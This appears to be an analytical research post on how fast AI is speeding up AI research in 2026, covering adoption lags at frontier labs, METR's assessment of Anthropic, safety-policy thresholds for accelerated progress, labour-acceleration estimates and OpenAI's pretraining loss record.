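*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. An adoption lag would weaken the first stage. Davidson's view changed most on that stage, because a moderate rise in ECI had produced a large increase in labour.

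Davidson was more cautious about the second stage. Progress has roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which rules out the view that a shortage of experiment compute cancels nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still become serious later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so labs would need bigger training runs to discover them. On the third stage, Davidson thought research effort had become slightly more productive than expected, partly because reinforcement learning had made progress easier.

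Davidson now expects AI research to be automated much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson is less bullish than Lifland and colleagues, but still expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion.

Other forecasts differ more widely. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he said that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for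 full automation, and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Adoption lags inside labs can explain only a little of this spread. Erdil's median for full automation is 13 years after the date Lifland and colleagues give for a superhuman AI researcher, but in the simplified version of Davidson's model, even a one-year lag in a lab added only a year and a half. Full automation of the economy could come long after AI takes over research, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Disagreements about how much progress depends on experiment compute, and about how quickly discoveries get harder, could also easily explain more of the spread than these lags do.

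The lag matters more for people who expect automated research soon. A shrinking lag moved the automation of coding from May 2028 to around November under Kokotajlo's August estimates. The same mistake in the November forecasts could move the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from late 2027 into 2028.

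## How long the lag lasts inside a frontier lab

The effect of an adoption lag on the pace of research depends on its length and on whether it is growing or shrinking.

Suppose the ability of a lab's models doubles every d months, and the lab always gets the full benefit of what its models could do L months earlier. If ability at month t is 2^(t/d), then:

ability in use = 2^((t − L)/d) = ability ÷ 2^(L/d)

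With a doubling time of d = 4 months and a lag of L = 6 months, the lab is behind by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Its use of AI still doubles every four months, as the models' ability does, so the factor is still 2.8 a year later. A constant lag delays every milestone by six months but doesn't lower the rate of growth.

A doubling time of four months is roughly right for one measure of AI ability. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in task horizons at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, though it forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. An AI that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to a researcher, so the 2.8 figure is only an illustration.

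A changing lag does affect the growth rate. If the lag grows by one month every four months, the lab absorbs only three months of improvement in every four, and its use of AI doubles every 5.3 months instead of every four. If the lag shrinks from six months to two over eight months, the lab absorbs 12 months of improvement in eight, and its use grows 8x instead of 4x. Growth returns to the old rate once the lag stops shrinking. Eliminating a six-month lag would multiply the lab's use by at most 2.8.

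All this assumes that the lag doesn't affect how fast models improve. If labs use AI to build better models, even a constant lag slows that improvement. In the extreme case, where AI does all the research and progress is proportional to the ability of the models in use, a six-month lag would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about seven months. Labs in late 2026 are somewhere between this case and the one where the lag has no effect on improvement.

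### Dated evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

A lab could measure L properly by recording the day a model became available to its staff and the day they began getting most of its benefit. No lab has published both dates, so any estimate has to rely on rougher ones.

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It reports that code output per engineer began to climb that year, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. On a log scale, the halfway point to the 8x of mid-2026 is about 2.8x. Anthropic probably reached that around the end of November 2025, given Kwa's figures of 2.5x for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 5.8x for the first quarter of 2026.

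That was nine or ten months after the preview. The lag was probably shorter than that, because the Claude of February 2025 almost certainly couldn't have supported the whole eightfold rise. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial were using similar models and got slower.

The lag could also have been much shorter. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, and associates the next quarter with Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview caused the jump from 2.5x to 5.8x, staff were benefiting greatly from it within three months. If the jump came from people learning to use the two Opus models, the lag was around three months or a little longer.

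At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to over $600 by mid-August, and must have passed half that level in late July or early August. If the models available in January already justified heavy use, researchers took about seven months to catch up. But if the steep rise from late July came from early access to GPT-6 Astra, they adopted the new model within weeks.

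| Evidence | Lag if the early models were already good enough | Lag if a newer model caused the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person at Anthropic | 9 to 10 months | Under 3 months |
| Agent spending by the median OpenAI researcher | About 7 months | Weeks |

The OpenAI dates show when people spent more, but the benefits may have come later. Three to six months seems a reasonable guess for how long individual researchers took to get most of the benefit of a new model for coding in 2026. With a four-month doubling time, that lag would put them behind by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. The lag is still much shorter than the years PyTorch took to spread. Changes to shared systems take longer. For example, Anthropic spent five months moving its source control.

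### Better models or better use

The estimates are wide because a better model and better use of the same model look almost identical in the data. Code per person at Anthropic grew 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.7 doublings in six months.

If the models' ability to produce useful code doubled every four months, staff put 6.7 months of improvement to use in those six months, and the lag hardly changed. If it doubled only every six months, they put about ten months of improvement to use, and the lag shrank by about four months. The code figures fit both cases equally well. But in the second case, growth in code output would soon slow from doubling every 3.6 months to every six, because the lag couldn't keep shrinking.

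Nobody knows how to convert task horizons into useful code, so they can't settle which doubling time is right. People also change their habits because a model has improved. According to an Anthropic researcher described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), staff used to skip some experiments because coding them would have taken a day or two, but with AI help they now try far more ideas. The model had to become good enough, and someone had to stop assuming that such experiments weren't worth the trouble.

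A lab could separate the two effects by giving a new model to a random half of its staff a month early. The half still using the old model would show how much people were improving through practice alone. No frontier lab seems to have tried this, perhaps because keeping half its staff off the best model for a month would slow its work too much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up a whole lab comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It also learned when each model, including unreleased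 ones, became available to most employees. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited the researchers in while preparing to go public. A company in that position might want to look fast to investors or safe to regulators, so it is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred.

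Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but couldn't show them what was missing. According to Brinsa, METR thinks readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

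Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

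Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggested that the gap arose either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make later growth look more dramatic than it was.

Data on unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. A single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing as before, could explain the results for public models alone. Mowshowitz points out that the newer internal models don't fit that explanation, and that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. This is still a substantial acceleration, though smaller than METR's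 headline figure.

#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But it thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

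The dates support METR's caution about 2025. Code per person was only 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of that year, and any resulting improvement in algorithms would have shown up only after a new model finished training. Widespread use of agents could therefore explain little of an acceleration that began in October. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on progress.

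The later months also have a serious rival explanation. After the assessment came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that progress at OpenAI had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have been getting the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

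OpenAI's faster pace lasted, so this explanation could account for either a jump or a lasting acceleration at Anthropic. It is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, but METR's reasons for that figure are redacted. METR saw the internal evidence, and the heavy use of agents by 2026 makes a large effect believable, but the 80% is still an informed guess that outsiders can't check. If AI's share were only half, a 1.9x acceleration would include a 1.45x speed-up from AI instead of 1.7x.

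METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Gains on those tasks may not carry over to deciding which experiments to run.

### The review of Anthropic's August risk report

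On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a condition for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might be above two. METR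 calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The choice of baseline matters more. METR's autumn estimate compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include a slow stretch. The policy compares recent progress with the fastest sustained rate, which would give a smaller ratio. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had met the threshold, and Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

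Anthropic's evidence had improved since its previous report. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk, and accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. METR also warned that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. By November, the two organisations were mainly trying to measure such an acceleration.

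### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers are working roughly ten times as fast rests on two formulas and an adjustment. If P is the overall speed-up due to AI and s is the share of progress that normally comes from better algorithms, then algorithms must be improving a times as fast:

a = (P − (1 − s)) / s

labour acceleration = a^(1/β)

β is the labour exponent from Greenblatt's formula. If s is between half and two thirds and β is 0.5, researchers must work 6.3 to 9 times as fast to double progress (P = 2), which is the upper part of Cotra's range.

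Most of these inputs are uncertain. The table uses two thirds for s. Three rows use 80% of one of METR's estimated accelerations as the part due to AI, and the 2x row starts from a doubling, as Cotra does.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (from the 1.4x estimate) | 3.5x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| 1.7x (from the 1.9x estimate) | 11x | 4.2x | 2.8x |
| 2x | 21x | 6.3x | 3.7x |
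| 2.5x (from the 2.9x estimate) | 51x | 11x | 5.4x |

Combining METR's central estimate with Cotra's exponent gives only 4.2x. Cotra gets to 10x by accounting for discoveries becoming harder to make. This step deserves more attention because it can easily double the answer.

A lab normally needs more research effort each year to keep its algorithms improving at the same rate. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6-fold. Allowing for some hiring, a fair guess is that a steady pace requires effort to double each year. If algorithms then improve 2.5 times as fast for three months, the lab makes 7.5 months' worth of discoveries. That puts it 4.5 months ahead of schedule, so it needs about 1.3 times as much effort to make the next discovery at the same speed.

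Total effort has to be 2.5 × 1.3, or about 3.2 times what it would otherwise have been. With β at 0.5, that requires a labour acceleration of 10.5x, very close to Cotra's figure. After six months, the required acceleration would be almost 18x. If the initial speed-up is 1.7x instead of 2x, the same method gives about 6x after three months and 9x after six.

The rapid growth in these numbers is a reason to doubt some of the assumptions. If non-AI factors made progress easier in late 2025, as Davidson thinks, the lab needed less extra labour to reach the same pace. For example, a new training method might open up a set of easy discoveries, and the lab wouldn't need ever more labour until those ran out.

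Cotra took as support a 12x figure that Anthropic's staff reported for their own work in October with the best internal model. It came from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In April, Greenblatt had cut the 4x from Anthropic's earlier survey to a serial labour acceleration of 1.55x. The same proportional discount would turn 12x into about 4.7x, though the two polls may not have overstated the effect equally. With β at 0.5, overall progress would then be about 1.8 times as fast, close to the 1.7x in the table.

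Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5x is also lower, but it covers only coding agents and uses data from the spring. If code per person kept growing at the rate it did between the first and second quarters, it would have reached about 14 times the old level by October. For people who used to spend half their time coding, Kwa's simplest formula takes the square root of that increase, which gives a speedup of about 3.7x. Adjusting for wordier code would lower this estimate, while including help with tasks other than coding would raise it.

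A labour acceleration of 4x to 6x seems easier to reconcile with all of this than one of 10x. It would still be very large, equivalent to every researcher doing about a month's work each week.

### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

On November 22, OpenAI published another kind of evidence about the pace of research. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and work as an assistant. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that labs should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

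OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

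This doesn't mean research became seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously through reasoning and other later training. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and may not have corrected the data for this. Its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

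OpenAI may also have been catching up on work it had put off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had already built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. This account fits the sudden break in the trend without assuming any help from AI.

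Loss has one advantage over benchmark scores for studying adoption lags, which is that it falls only when the training itself improves. A better harness or more time to think can raise a model's benchmark scores, but neither changes how well it predicted text after pretraining. It is harder to tell why the training improved. The lab might have used more compute or found better algorithms, and its researchers might have found those algorithms with or without agents. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing the compute behind each model. If loss fell much faster at a fixed amount of compute, better algorithms or data would be the likely cause.

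The two companies may also differ in where their progress comes from. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In a December 5 note, METR hypothesized that OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break that the broader capability indexes don't because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Longer reasoning can raise a benchmark score but doesn't improve loss. METR says it vetted the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

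Widespread use of agents can't have started the acceleration, though a few heavy users may have contributed. The break in the trend came in February 2026, when the median OpenAI researcher was spending close to nothing on agents, and the first models after the break must have begun training even earlier. The median researcher's spending rose steeply only in late July, too late to have much effect on any model in OpenAI's record except perhaps the newest.
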